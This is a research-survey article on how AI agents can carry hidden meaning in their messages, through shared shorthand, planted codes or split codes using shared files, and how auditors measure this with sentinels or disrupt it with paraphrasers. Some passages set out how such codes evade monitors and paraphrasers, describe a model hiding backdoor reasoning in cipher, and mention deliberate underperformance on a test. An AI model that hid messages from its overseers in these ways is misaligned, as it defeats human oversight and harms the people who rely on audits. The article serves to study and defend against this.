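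Earlier studies had found that models do not shorten their descriptions unprompted, so Vaduguru and colleagues trained a model to do it. The speaker model, based on Google's Gemma 3 12B, described one of four pictures for a listener to identify. Each game had 20 turns, and each picture came up five times. In training, the speaker wrote four candidate descriptions per turn, a second model guessed the picture from each, and the training favoured the shortest description that led to a correct guess. In later games with human listeners, messages about photographs shrank by 41% while success rose by 16%. For tangrams, which are abstract figures made from puzzle pieces, messages shrank by 29% and success rose by 27%.

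The shorthand depended on rewarding both success and brevity. Messages grew by 7% over a game when training favoured success alone, and a simulated listener's accuracy fell almost to chance when it favoured only brevity. Training data from people can also help. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, improved models' performance in such games using only material from natural human conversations.

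Companies want their agents to succeed, and they pay for model output roughly by length. A supplier that trains agents for both success and brevity can end up with agents that use private shorthand, even if it never intended to hide anything. Vaduguru and colleagues describe the conventions in their experiment as legible to human listeners, which is encouraging, but those listeners had played from the start and had seen the right picture after every guess. For one tangram, the speaker at first mentioned a triangular tail and later left it out without losing accuracy. Someone who joined at the end would have to identify the picture without that detail.

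### No key and no intention to hide

A private convention can mislead an auditor just as steganography does, but the causes and remedies differ. Overhearers can fail to follow a conversation even when nobody is trying to confuse them. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) list experiments on how well overhearers understand partners and, separately, experiments on partners who try to conceal what they are referring to.

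Shorthand has no key that an auditor could demand. If the auditor asks the researcher agent whether it hid anything, the agent may honestly answer "no". Statistical tests for steganography do not help much either, because in shorthand the innocent text itself carries the extra meaning.

Steganographers can agree on a key outside the log, but partners who learn from each other build their convention from past messages and their outcomes. Much of that history may still exist, which gives the auditor one advantage.

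### The best possible reader and the actual one

Two quantities from Dineen and colleagues separate what a sender's wording gives away from what a particular reader gets out of it. Suppose there are $K$ equally likely states. Let $q(m\mid s)$ be the chance that the sender writes message $m$ in state $s$, and $r(s\mid m)$ the chance that the reader, seeing $m$, guesses $s$. Then

$$V=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{m}\max_{s}\,q(m\mid s),\qquad J=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{s}\sum_{m}q(m\mid s)\,r(s\mid m).$$

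$V$ is the highest accuracy that a reader can reach by knowing the sender's habits exactly. $J$ is the accuracy that a given reader reaches. $J$ can never exceed $V$, because the best any reader can do with a message is to always name the state that most often produces it.

Suppose the researcher agent handles bank details in one of four equally likely ways: it phones the contractor, checks a bank letter, copies last year's entry or does nothing. It writes that the details are "confirmed" after a call, that they "match" after checking a letter, and that they "look in order" in the other two cases. A reader who knows this always identifies the call and the letter, but has to guess between the other two cases and is right half the time. This reader's overall chance of being right is $V=\tfrac14(1+1+1)=0.75$, while a newcomer who guesses among all four at random has $J=0.25$. Both have read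 the same sentences, so the 0.50 gap comes entirely from the newcomer not knowing the researcher's habits.

An auditor who assumes that words have their usual meanings risks doing worse than by guessing. In one game that openly allowed signalling, Dineen and colleagues had a sender use sentences about the weather to stand for numbers, in an order that clashed with the obvious one from clear skies to thunderstorms. New receivers got every number wrong before they had any feedback, so their $J$ was 0.

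Both definitions treat the states as equally likely, which they seldom are in business. If the researcher checks 95 of every 100 invoices, a reader who assumes every invoice was checked will be right 95% of the time without opening the log, but wrong about the five unchecked invoices, which are the ones that matter.

In the main experiment by Dineen and colleagues, the receiver recovered the withheld value from monitor-approved messages in 98.8% of the final checks. Without its history, it recovered the value in 26.2%, close to the 25% expected by chance. $J$ was therefore about 0.99 with the history and 0.26 without it, on identical text. The monitor was in effect a newcomer too, since it judged each message without the agents' history.

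### Reading an old log once the facts are known

An auditor who starts as a newcomer can learn what the agents' messages mean. The log keeps the wording, and the facts often come out after an incident. If the auditor can match enough old messages to what was true at the time, the sender's habits should become visible, and $J$ should rise towards $V$.

Dineen and colleagues have some evidence for this from the simpler version of their study, which used four ready-made summaries. After each game, they matched every sentence in the final messages to the true value it most often accompanied, then applied this mapping to earlier messages not used to build it. On fourth-round messages, the mapping beat the receiver's guesses in that round by 9.7 percentage points (95% interval 2.3 to 17.7). The early messages already distinguished the values before the receiver had learned to interpret them.

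The evidence is only suggestive. The interval included zero in the other three comparisons, made before play and after eight and sixteen rounds. Most of the gain at round four came from the nine games that ended with perfect accuracy.

Another of their tests may be more useful to auditors, because it needs no access to the secret. In 30 games with Claude Sonnet 5 as sender and GPT-5.6 Sol as receiver, a simple program assigned each sentence the guess that had most often succeeded when the receiver saw it. The program interpreted 61.3% of the final messages correctly, compared with 64.7% for the receiver. It worked because every success confirmed that the guess was right. Auditors may not need a long record. In the main experiment, a receiver that could see only its last eight rounds still answered 95.6% of the final checks correctly. But those rounds included the receiver's own actions and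 their outcomes, which a plain message log lacks.

Besides the four entries, the roofer's insurer would therefore need the earlier reports word for word, since a summary could merge "confirmed" and "look in order" into one phrase. It would also need to know which bank details the researcher actually looked up. The loss can show this for one invoice at most. For the others, the evidence is in the transcript of the researcher's tool calls, which the researcher's supplier holds and may not want to share.

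An auditor can also find a code that isn't there. Suppose the auditor has ten old invoices, five checked and five not, and looks at 250 features of wording, each of which appears in a report half the time regardless of the facts. Each feature has a 2 in 1,024 chance of separating the two groups perfectly, in one direction or the other, so on average about half a feature will do so by luck. With a thousand features, about two will. To guard against this, the auditor can look for the pattern in some invoices and test it on others. A feature that fit the first ten by luck has about one chance in a thousand of sorting ten more correctly. The test only works if the agents' habit stayed the same throughout, so the auditor should compare invoices from the same period and be wary of any set that spans a model update.

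Real messages also vary more than a choice of four sentences. In free text, the exact wording may never recur, so the auditor has to decide which variations count as the same message. Dineen and colleagues found that updates about different findings could differ only slightly. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether the agents or an auditor could decode old free-text messages from a stored history.

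Even a mapping that passes every test shows only what could be inferred from the researcher's wording, not whether the planner had inferred it. At round four, the messages contained more information than the receiver could yet use. An insurer who decoded such a message years later might wrongly conclude that the planner knew the account was unchecked. To find out whether it knew, the insurer would have to check whether the planner had treated "look in order" invoices differently in its earlier decisions.

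Keeping the log also creates a risk, because anyone else who obtains it and learns a few of the true values can attempt the same decoding. If the agents' wording has been revealing one supplier's confidential data, a competitor could recover that data from the same log an auditor would use to discover the leak.

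## Measuring hidden content by what the receiver does with it

An insurer that wants to know what "look in order" meant to the planner could look at what the planner did after reading it. Anwar and colleagues turn this idea into a general test. Agents rarely have a use for hidden content in itself. The prisoners hid their messages to escape, and the planner needs to know which invoices are risky. If content is worth hiding, it should sooner or later change what the receiver does, and an auditor can look for that change. This could work even when the coded text matches innocent text exactly and reading it would reveal nothing. The auditor also doesn't need to collect samples of innocent text.

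### Information relative to a reader

Shannon's theory of information measures what a text reveals to a reader of unlimited ability, which may be far more than an actual reader learns. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages that contain a lot of information about an opponent's plans by Shannon's measure, but teach nothing to someone who can't break the cipher. The paper therefore measures information relative to a class of readers, and calls the result usable information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that decrypting a text increases its usable information, whereas no amount of processing can add information under Shannon's measure.

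Let $Y$ be the fact in question, such as whether the researcher agent checked the bank details. $X$ is what the reader already knows, such as the amount and the due date, and $Z$ is the message. Each reader $d$ in the class $\mathcal D$ gives an answer, and a utility function $u$ scores that answer against the truth. The usable information in the message is the best average score that the class can reach with it, minus the best without it:

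$$I_{\mathcal D}(Z\to Y\mid X)=\sup_{d\in\mathcal D}\mathbb E\big[u(Y,d(X,Z))\big]-\sup_{d\in\mathcal D}\mathbb E\big[u(Y,d(X))\big].$$

Xu and colleagues score a reader by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer. With that score and no limit on the readers, the formula reduces to Shannon's measure. Anwar and colleagues allow any score, partly because comparing probabilities from different language models is unreliable, and partly because overseers usually care about something simpler, like the share of correct answers. The class of readers must include some that ignore the message, so usable information can never be negative, though it can be zero, as when a message is in French and the readers know only English.

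The choice of score matters a great deal when the dangerous cases are rare. In the earlier example, where 95 of every 100 invoices were checked, suppose the planner can tell from the wording which five the researcher skipped. The message raises plain accuracy by only five points, because always answering "checked" already scores 95%. If each unchecked invoice counts as much as nineteen checked ones, always answering "checked" scores 50% and the planner scores 100%. The message then adds 50 points, which is closer to its value to someone about to lose €48,000.

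### The sentinel and the gap

The planner's gain alone doesn't show that anything was hidden, because a message in perfectly open English would help it too. Anwar and colleagues therefore add a sentinel, a trusted reader that is about as capable as the receiver but doesn't know the code. Both answer the same question, with and without the message. The steganographic gap is the difference between their gains, and its normalised form divides that difference by the receiver's gain:

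$$\Delta = I_{\text{rec}}-I_{\text{sen}},\qquad \widetilde\Delta=\frac{\Delta}{I_{\text{rec}}}=1-\frac{I_{\text{sen}}}{I_{\text{rec}}}.$$

Suppose half of the invoices in a test are unchecked, and both readers can only guess which ones until they see the researcher's message. With the message, the planner is right 90% of the time and the sentinel 60%. The planner has gained 40 points and the sentinel 10, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing that by the planner's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.75, which means the sentinel could not use three quarters of what the planner could use in the message.

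Reports should give the plain figure alongside the normalised one, because a message that lifts the planner by four points and the sentinel by one also scores 0.75 but hardly matters. Small tests are also noisy. If each of the four percentages in the example comes from 100 separate invoices, the 30-point gap has a margin of error of about 18 points either way.

The measure includes the older theory as a special case. If the task is to decide whether a message hides anything, and the receiver always knows, the normalised gap equals one minus the total variation distance between innocent and steganographic text. A code that is perfect by Cachin's definition therefore has a gap of 1.

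The gap is an average over many messages, whereas an investigator often has to explain one. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* describes a pointwise version of usable information, which compares the probability a reader gives to the truth before and after seeing a particular message. Unlike the average, it can be negative. Suppose the researcher did not check the roofer's account. If "look in order" raises the planner's probability that the account went unchecked from 50% to 90%, the message gives the planner $\log_2(0.9/0.5)\approx 0.85$ bits. If an auditor takes the phrase at face value and lowers that probability from 50% to 20%, the message gives the auditor $\log_2(0.2/0.5)\approx -1.32$ bits, which means the auditor would have been better off without it.

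### Tests with planted codes

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on codes they had planted themselves. One model wrote out its reasoning on a problem and later served as the receiver. The receiver and the sentinel then had to answer a question immediately, with or without seeing the reasoning.

In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, solved school maths problems. The researchers scrambled a growing share of the words in its reasoning before showing it to a second copy of the model, while the first copy always saw the original. The gap between the two copies' scores was −1 point with nothing scrambled, 24 points with half the words scrambled and 59 points with all of them. The gap was more or less certain to grow, because the researchers were withholding readable text from the second copy. The test shows that the measure responds to the amount of encoding, but it did not measure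 how well models hide things.

A weaker sentinel, Qwen2.5-3B, solved 15% of the problems alone and 93% with the unscrambled reasoning, while the receiver went from 32% to 91%. The sentinel gained more because it started lower, so the gap was −19 points. With a quarter of the words scrambled, the gap was still slightly below zero, whereas the larger sentinel already showed a gap of 5 points. An auditor who relied on the smaller model would have missed the encoding.

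The gap also depends on the question. The scrambling did not change digits, so the researchers wrote the numbers out as words in the main test. When they kept the digits, the sentinel could still find the answers to the maths problems, and the gap stayed below one point even with every word scrambled. When the question was whether the same reasoning contained a remark about being under evaluation, which the researchers had inserted in about half of the cases, the gap was 45 points.

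In a more realistic test, Anwar and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B to use code words while tracking a series of coin flips. One copy used four code words, another used two of those four, and a third used none. When the receiver knew all four and the sentinel none, the receiver gained 52 points from the reasoning and the sentinel about four, for a normalised gap of 0.92. When the sentinel knew two of the four words, the gap fell to 0.29. When the receiver used two code words and the sentinel knew neither, the gap was 0.70. The sentinel was missing two words in each of the last two cases, so an auditor couldn't have predicted the gap by counting unfamiliar words. Presumably a reader who knows half the words can work out the others from context.

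Sentinels also did better when they reasoned for longer. The researchers made two of them, the 3B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, continue reasoning about a coded text up to a set length. As that length grew, the gap shrank and the sentinels more often spelled out what the code words meant. This suggests that an auditor should not rely on a model's quick first reading, though longer reasoning would probably help much less against a code with a proper secret key.

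The last of these tests is the least convincing. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of reasoning in cipher. The model then planted a backdoor in a program, a hidden fault triggered by one particular input, and each reader had to identify that input. With GPT-5 as sentinel, the normalised gap rose from 0.32 to 1.00 as the number of examples grew. Anwar and colleagues take this to mean that the receiver was getting better at hiding its reasoning.

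After 5,000 training examples, the receiver could recover the input from its own reasoning 87% of the time, but after 6,000 it could do so only 24% of the time. The plain gap to GPT-5 therefore fell from 56 points to 24, even though the normalised gap rose to its maximum. With GPT-5-mini as sentinel, the normalised gap also fell, from 0.55 to 0.35. The percentages for the largest training set are consistent with 17 cases tried five times each, so the sample may have been very small.

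GPT-5 also often returned an empty reply when given the cipher, perhaps because of its safety training. A sentinel that doesn't answer gets the same score as one that can't read the message, and the gap grows in both cases. GPT-4.1, an older model that did answer, had a gap of only 0.10 after 5,000 examples. Anyone who uses this measure should read the sentinel's replies as well as score them.

### Loan summaries that any model could read

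A message can mislead an auditor without hiding anything from a capable reader. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) introduced a task in which a model summarises a loan application and then decides on the loan from its summary alone. Anwar and colleagues built a version with Qwen2.5-7B. In their data, the correct decision depended only on nationality, with every English applicant to be refused and every Welsh applicant accepted. The sensible rule of accepting anyone whose income exceeds their expenses would be right only 70% of the time.

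The model did not discover how to exploit this by itself, so the researchers first rewarded it for writing gloomy summaries of English applicants and cheerful ones of Welsh applicants, and penalised it for mentioning nationality. They then trained it on the loan decisions. It reached about 90% accuracy, more than the applicants' finances could explain, so nationality was influencing the decisions through the tone of the summaries.

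Anwar and colleagues used the trained model as receiver and the original model as sentinel, and asked both which nationality an applicant had. The receiver was right 44% of the time and the sentinel 46%. The summary helped neither of them, so the gap was zero. The trained model had learned to write differently about English and Welsh applicants, but it couldn't tell them apart when it read its own summaries.

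They also asked for the loan decision, and here the summary helped both models, since both could read its tone. Each reached 88%. The normalised gap was −1.00 because the sentinel started lower, not because it understood the summaries better. The receiver gained 11 points, and a normalised gap of −1.00 implies that the sentinel gained twice as much. Since both finished at 88%, the sentinel must have started at about 66% and the receiver at about 77%.

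Anwar and colleagues conclude that the tone was an encoding but not a steganographic one, because any capable model could use it. That is correct by their definition, but an auditor who took a gap of zero as a sign that nothing was wrong would have approved a lending system that decided by nationality.

A human auditor with the full log could easily do the same. Suppose two applicants each earn €40,000 and spend €37,000 a year. The Welsh applicant's summary says that a steady income covers all expenses, while the English applicant's says that expenses leave very little to spare. Both statements are true. An auditor who reads the English applicant's summary will correctly expect a refusal and will probably attribute it to the thin margin. The auditor has understood the message just as the receiver did, so the premise about reading holds. But the log doesn't show why the sender made that summary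 gloomy. The gap can't show this either, because it compares two readers of the message and the reason lies with the sender.

To find the bias, the auditor would have to compare many summaries with the applicants' nationalities, or submit the same application twice with only the nationality changed. Farquhar and colleagues report a counterfactual score for this purpose and conclude from it that nationality did not affect the decisions of a model trained with their method.

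Further training can turn an open signal into a private one. According to Anwar and colleagues, the model that Farquhar and colleagues trained by ordinary reinforcement learning also began by signalling through tone. After many more training steps, it switched to a code that gave it an advantage over an untrained model. An auditor who measured a gap of zero early in training would have to measure again after each update.

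### The same signal with a different sentinel

Anwar and colleagues returned to loan summaries with a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and taught it six codes for nationality. Two were in the formatting, two in the wording and two in the meaning of the text. English applicants were always accepted and Welsh applicants always refused. The trained receiver decided every case correctly from the coded summaries. The sentinel, which had learned the same task from 1,500 ordinary summaries, was right between 48% and 74% of the time, leaving gaps of 27 to 52 points.

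One of the six codes described an applicant's education and work in flattering or unflattering terms. This closely resembles the tone used in the earlier experiment, but this time the gap was 28 points. The difference is probably due to the sentinel. The untrained model in the earlier experiment treated a favourable summary as a reason to accept, while this one had learned to decide by the finances and largely ignored the flattery. A similar signal therefore counted as open with one sentinel and hidden with another, so an auditor who reports a gap should also state which model served as the sentinel and what it had learned beforehand.

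Two of the gaps were unusually large, for different reasons. In the first, of 52 points, the coded summaries were longer and more hedged than those familiar to the sentinel, and it accepted nearly every applicant. When the researchers had it rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, so about a third of the gap had come from unfamiliar writing. In the second, of 48 points, the code added made-up concerns about matters that the application didn't cover. The receiver had learned to treat these as a signal, but they misled the sentinel. This part of the gap is real, and such decoys could mislead human auditors too.

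### What an auditor needs for the test

Anwar and colleagues list three conditions for using the measure. The auditor must be able to capture a message and show it separately to the receiver and the sentinel. The auditor must also be able to test their reactions without real consequences. Finally, the hidden content must take effect within the time the test covers.

A model's reasoning text meets all three conditions fairly easily, but the invoice case is harder. To replay the 9:06 message, the auditor needs the planner with the model version and memory it had that morning, and a supplier may have changed both by the time the roofer phones. A message log contains neither, so a company that wants to keep this test available would have to save the receiver's state along with its messages. Safe testing is the easiest part, because the planner can work on a copy of the payment system that moves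 no money. The third condition fails if the planner only acts on the hidden content weeks later, for instance when the roofer's next invoice arrives.

The replay must also include everything else the receiver could consult. Anwar and colleagues prove this with a code split between a message and a file. Let $Y$ be 1 if the researcher skipped the check and 0 otherwise, and let $W$ be a random bit in a file that both agents can open. The researcher hides $S=Y\oplus W$ in its message, where $S$ is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. The planner can't learn anything about $Y$ from $S$ alone, so an auditor who replays the message without the file will measure a gap of zero, however well the planner can decode it. With the file, the planner recovers $Y$ every time by computing $S\oplus W$. The omitted file could be something like the contractor records from the first section, which no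 message mentions.

A second theorem shows that for any finite list of questions, some message shows no gap on any of them but does show one on a question outside the list. Such a message must be useless for every question on the list, so each question the auditor adds leaves less room for hidden content. An auditor of payments can begin with obvious questions, such as whether the sender checked the account and whether it expects the payment to be reversed. This measure will always miss content that affects no decision, including the watermarks that some providers embed in a model's text to identify its origin. A statistical test might detect a watermark, but an auditor looking for the cause of a loss doesn't need to find one.

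A gap above zero can also arise without any code, because the receiver may be better than the sentinel at interpreting the message. In an example from Anwar and colleagues, the message is a noisy measurement of a yes-or-no fact. A competent reader can get the fact right 69% of the time, but the sentinel can't interpret the measurement and is right 50% of the time, so the gap is 19 points. Anwar and colleagues suggest using several sentinels of different ability, because a gap that persists with very capable ones is less likely to come from a difference in skill. Even then, the gap doesn't show whether the sender meant to hide anything, because a private meaning that two agents had drifted into would produce the same gap as a deliberate code.

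Prompting may also fail to bring out a model's best performance, which makes the gap too large if that model is the sentinel and too small if it is the receiver. A receiver that recognises the test could also do badly on purpose, although Anwar and colleagues argue that it would have to guess how well an undisclosed sentinel was doing to match it.

### From one model to two agents

In all of these experiments, the receiver read text that it had written itself. Anwar and colleagues call the extension to separate agents trivial, which is true of the formulas. In a business, though, the sender and receiver may be different models from different suppliers, and their shared code may depend on a history that neither has in full. The website of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, lists the paper for 2026, but nobody seems to have replicated the results independently yet.

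*Think Fast* (2026) includes a test in which one model hides one to five bits in its solution to a maths problem, using a method the researchers supply. A separate model, always Claude Sonnet 4.6, has to recover them. The sender's score is the share of bits recovered, and guessing would give 50%. The test is meant to evaluate the sender, but the score doesn't compare the receiver with a sentinel, so a solution that stated the bits openly would score as well as one that hid them.

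In the experiment by Dineen and colleagues, the receiver could read the confidential value only with its history of earlier rounds. This comes much closer to what Anwar and colleagues describe. The receiver beat guessing by 73.8 points with its history and by 1.2 points without it. If we treat the receiver without its history as the sentinel, the gap is 72.6 points and the normalised gap is 0.98. Both readers were the same model, so skill can't explain the difference.

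A copy of the receiver with an empty memory is therefore a good sentinel for meanings that agents develop through use, but not for a code learned in training, because every copy would know it. To detect such a code, the auditor needs the model as it was before that training, as in the first loan experiment, or a model from another developer. A closely related model may still read the code too well to be a good sentinel. In the cipher experiment, Anwar and colleagues suspected that GPT-4.1 had read the code well as the sentinel partly because the receiver was a trained version of the same model.

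For the roofer's invoice, the insurer could ask the planner's supplier to run two copies of the planner, one with the memory it had that morning and one with none. Both would read a few hundred of the researcher's old reports and judge, for each one, whether the researcher had really checked the account. If the copy with the memory is right far more often, the planner had learned to get information from those reports that isn't in their ordinary meaning.

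## Rewriting messages before delivery

Comparing two copies of the planner can expose a private meaning, but only after the money has gone. To disrupt such meanings before delivery, the company could try putting a paraphraser between the agents, a model that rewords each message before the receiver sees it. Suppose the researcher agent has been spelling out an account number through its choice among four equally suitable wordings. After a thorough rewrite, the planner can no longer tell which of the four the researcher chose. This works even if the company doesn't suspect that a code exists.

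The phrase "look in order" is harder to deal with. A careful paraphraser will change "confirmed" to something like "verified" and "look in order" to "appear to be correct", but it has to keep the difference in strength because an honest researcher might have intended it. The planner then only has to learn what "appear to be correct" stands for, which may take a few more invoices.

### Wording and content

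Let $S$ be the secret, $M$ the message and $C$ its content, meaning everything that a faithful paraphrase would keep. Since a message determines its own content, the information it gives about the secret splits into two parts:

$$I(S;M)=I(S;C)+I(S;M\mid C).$$

The first part comes from the message's content and the second from its wording. A perfect paraphraser writes its new text from the content alone, so it removes only the second part. If the researcher hides two bits in the wording of a message and one more in whether it mentions the delivery date, a perfect rewrite leaves one bit. A paraphraser that also dropped the date would remove that bit too, but it would be censoring the message.

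Real paraphrasers remove less from the wording than this and damage the content more. Anwar and colleagues tested two of them on their six codes in loan summaries. The trained receiver had read all six codes without error before paraphrasing. They told the first paraphraser to restate the text and keep all details, and the second to disrupt any feature that might carry a signal while preserving the meaning. Each rewrote 1,000 summaries per code. The table gives the receiver's accuracy on the rewritten summaries, compared with 50% for guessing.

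| Where the code was | After the mild paraphraser | After the harsh paraphraser |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting (two codes) | 100% and 96% | 61% and 74% |
| Wording (two codes) | 84% and 50% | 38% and 52% |
| Meaning (two codes) | 100% and 100% | 95% and 100% |

The codes carried by the messages' meaning survived, as the formula predicts. The mild paraphraser also left three of the other four codes largely intact, although all four were simple. The 38% figure is below chance, presumably because the harsh paraphraser's vocabulary happened to resemble one side of the code. Anwar and colleagues point out that codes that emerge from reinforcement learning may be less sharply defined than these planted ones and easier to degrade.

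A paraphraser will normally keep a text's pattern of reasoning, which can also carry a hidden message. In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) divided models' written reasoning into steps and encoded one bit in each step by whether it displayed a certain kind of reasoning. They compared this code with one based on stock phrases, using four open models on maths problems and science questions. After an ordinary paraphrase, the receiver recovered the whole message more often from the reasoning code in all eight combinations of model and subject. With GPT-OSS-120B on maths, for example, it recovered 54% of messages from the reasoning code and 18% from the phrase code.

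On the science questions, however, even the phrases survived intact in 76% to 90% of cases, so the paraphrasers left much of the wording unchanged. The choice of paraphraser also mattered more than the choice of reader. When Zhou and May used a different model to paraphrase the maths solutions, recovery rose by 29 points for one source model and fell by 38 for another. A company can't assume that a paraphraser will perform in its system as it did in someone else's test.

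Zhou and May also tried telling the paraphraser which kind of reasoning to make uniform. On the science questions, the share of whole messages recovered then fell by 58 to 72 percentage points on the three models tested, to between 20% and 41%. But an auditor would first have to identify which habit of reasoning carried the code, which is the harder problem. The researchers supplied the code themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that models would invent one like it.

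### Codes that adapt to the paraphraser

Paraphrasing became the usual defence against hidden content in models' reasoning after Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured how much hidden information survived it. They trained models to encode their reasoning in a way that improved task scores but that users could not follow. Under the right conditions, paraphrasing limited even their best encoding scheme to 3 bits of hidden information per kilobyte of text (about 1,000 characters).

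At that rate, sixty invoice reports of 200 characters each could carry at most 36 bits, compared with 120 bits if the sender could choose freely among four wordings in each report. That is enough for a ten-digit bank account number but not an eighteen-digit one. The researcher needs far fewer bits to mark a few unchecked invoices, and can send one bit in about 330 characters. A limit like this therefore protects long secrets much better than short ones.

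Roger and Greenblatt built their own schemes and measured how well they survived paraphrasing. A code could survive better if whatever produces it has been adapting to the paraphraser. Mathew and colleagues studied hiding that arises under this pressure in *Hidden in Plain Text* (2025). According to Dineen and colleagues, Mathew's team produced collusion both by training the models themselves and by leaving them unchanged while separate learner models read batches of labelled examples and rewrote the agents' instructions. Anwar and colleagues describe the hiding as emerging through training against an overseer, without a supplied code. Both groups cite the work as evidence that steganographic strategies can resist paraphrasing, which Dineen and colleagues say happens when the strategies are optimised against it. A supplier's advertised results against ready-made codes are therefore weak evidence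 of how well its paraphraser will work against agents that keep learning.

Dineen and colleagues tested paraphrasing in the game in which a receiver learned to extract a confidential finding from approved messages, both before and after the agents had learned. A separate copy of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that played both agents, rewrote the messages. It saw only the message and the public report it was supposed to summarise. Neither agent knew about the rewriting.

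First, the researchers rewrote the final messages of ten games but left the receiver's history of earlier messages unaltered. The receiver had identified the finding in 158 of 160 cases (98.8%) before the rewriting, and did so in 72 (45%) afterwards. Some rewrites had changed the facts, which could have caused part of the drop. But in the 28 cases where the original and the rewrite stated the same supported facts, correct answers still fell from 28 to 12 (43%), evidently because the wording had carried much of the information about the finding.

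A score of 45% sounds like a failed code, but guessing among four findings would give 25%. If the findings are equally likely and the errors fall evenly on the three wrong answers, each message still carries

$$2-\left[0.45\log_2\frac{1}{0.45}+0.55\log_2\frac{3}{0.55}\right]\approx 0.14\ \text{bits}.$$

The same calculation gives about 1.9 bits before the rewriting, so the paraphraser removed more than nine tenths of the information. Evenly spread errors convey the least information, so more than 0.14 bits would get through if the receiver tended to confuse two particular findings.

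The remaining signal is dangerous when the secret stays the same for a long time. Suppose the sender signals the same finding in sixty messages, and the receiver guesses separately each time, then settles on its most frequent answer. That answer will be right about 99% of the time if the errors are independent. If the sender repeated one sentence and the paraphraser always rewrote it the same way, the receiver would only make the same mistake sixty times. Dineen and colleagues drew a new finding in every round, so they didn't test repetition. In the roofer's case, a fact such as "this contractor's details are never checked" could leak slowly through many reports, but whether the researcher had checked a particular invoice would have to get through in one or two.

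In the second test, three new pairs of agents had the paraphraser between them from the first exchange. They learned more slowly, and all three were behind matched pairs without it after twenty rounds. By round sixty, their receivers identified the finding in 12, 14 and 14 of 16 checks, while the matched pairs scored 16 out of 16. Converted in the same way, the three scores are at least 0.8, 1.3 and 1.3 bits per message, though these figures are rough because each pair had only sixteen checks. Without their histories, the three receivers got 2, 0 and 6 right, so they had learned to read the rewritten text.

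The sender in this game saw what the receiver did after each message and whether that was right, so it could keep the differences that survived rewriting and drop the others. The pairs probably adapted this way, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause. The paraphraser's factual errors may also have helped, if it made different errors for different findings. The original and the rewrite both stayed within the report and stated the same facts in only ten of the 48 final checks. The receivers got nine of those ten right, which suggests that the channel didn't depend on errors, though the receivers' histories may have contained some.

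The second test is more relevant than the first for a company whose agents work together for months. A new paraphraser might cut leakage sharply initially, but the agents might then adapt and restore much of it. Switching paraphrasers from time to time could reduce leakage again, but Dineen and colleagues did not test this. Either way, the company should measure leakage after the agents have had time to adapt.

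### The cost to the work

In the ten games with rewritten final messages, 45 of the 160 rewrites changed the stated status of some computer logs. The sender had written that the logs were available or awaiting review, and the paraphraser wrote that someone was reviewing them. This change is easy to miss, but a similar change to a sentence about bank details could cost €48,000.

Anwar and colleagues found the same conflict between disrupting a code and keeping the facts. They used a model to compare 600 original summaries with their rewrites, and it rated the content as preserved in 97% of cases for the mild paraphraser and 84% for the harsh one. In one summary, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenditures of $18,742. Elsewhere, twelve years of employment became "a decade and a half", and an exact sum became "more than $11,000".

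The sentinel also decided 2,000 cases from summaries that contained no code. Harsh paraphrasing reduced its overall accuracy only from 69% to 66%, but its accuracy fell from 67% to 59% on applications it should have refused and rose from 71% to 74% on those it should have accepted. The vaguer text had lost the details of high expenses and negative cash flow that justify a refusal. A company that checked only overall accuracy would have missed that the paraphrasing made its lending more generous.

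Rewriting messages could cause more problems for agents that write software together, because their messages contain many exact names and values. A rewrite that reads well can still change one of them and break the program.

A payment system could reduce the damage by copying names, amounts and account numbers into the rewritten message unchanged. An honest sender has little choice about these details, so they leave little room for a code. The free text around them leaves more. For example, a company needs a paraphraser to preserve the difference between whether the researcher "checked" an account or "looked at" it, but two agents could also give that choice of words a private meaning.

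### A paraphraser that makes the code legible

Paraphrasing can close the gap between what the receiver and the sentinel get from a message, either by taking information away from the receiver or by giving the sentinel the same information. The second is far more useful to an auditor because it leaves a text that people can read.

Anwar and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, as a paraphraser to rewrite the reasoning of the model that used four code words to track coin flips. The training rewarded a small gap between how well the receiver and the sentinel could use the reasoning. It also penalised any rewrite that changed the receiver's answer, so the paraphraser gained nothing by garbling the text. The gap almost disappeared, because the sentinel could now use the reasoning and the receiver still understood it. A second paraphraser, trained only to preserve the answer and do well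 at the task, did not have this effect.

To train such a paraphraser, a company needs the receiver itself, a trusted sentinel and many questions with known answers. For the invoices, the company would again have to get the researcher's transcripts from its supplier. The four code words also had fixed meanings, unlike a phrase whose meaning drifts as the agents work together.

Using the rewrite as evidence raises another problem. A paraphraser could earn the same reward by working out the right answer from other clues and writing it into the text as by learning to translate the code. This hardly matters with coin flips, but if a rewritten report includes the statement "the researcher did not check the account", an insurer needs to know whether that was in the original message or was the paraphraser's guess. One precaution would be to give the paraphraser the messages without the invoices and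 see whether its translations remain accurate.

### Paraphrasing as a test for hidden reasoning

Fabien Roger, one of the authors of the 2023 paper, later turned paraphrasing into a test, in *Do reasoning models use their scratch-pad like we do?* (2025). The test addresses the worry that a model has learned to encode its reasoning during reinforcement learning. Anwar and colleagues describe the procedure:

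1. Collect reasoning from the trained model on problems that it solved correctly.
2. Have another model paraphrase it.
3. Take two copies of the base model, as it was before the reinforcement learning, and train one on the original reasoning and the other on the paraphrases.
4. Compare the two copies on new problems.

If the originals contained hidden content that helped, the copy trained on them should score higher. Equal scores suggest that any hidden content made no difference. Anthropic used this procedure for the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report it published with the model in February 2026. Anwar and colleagues wrote in April that no other leading developer had publicly reported a test to rule out encoded reasoning.

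Both results have innocent and worrying explanations, as Roger acknowledged. Equal scores can mean that there was no code, that the code survived the paraphrasing and both copies learned it, or that there were too few examples for either copy to learn it. Unequal scores can mean that the paraphraser destroyed a code, but it may also have destroyed legitimate reasoning steps or produced text that is harder to learn from for some unrelated reason.

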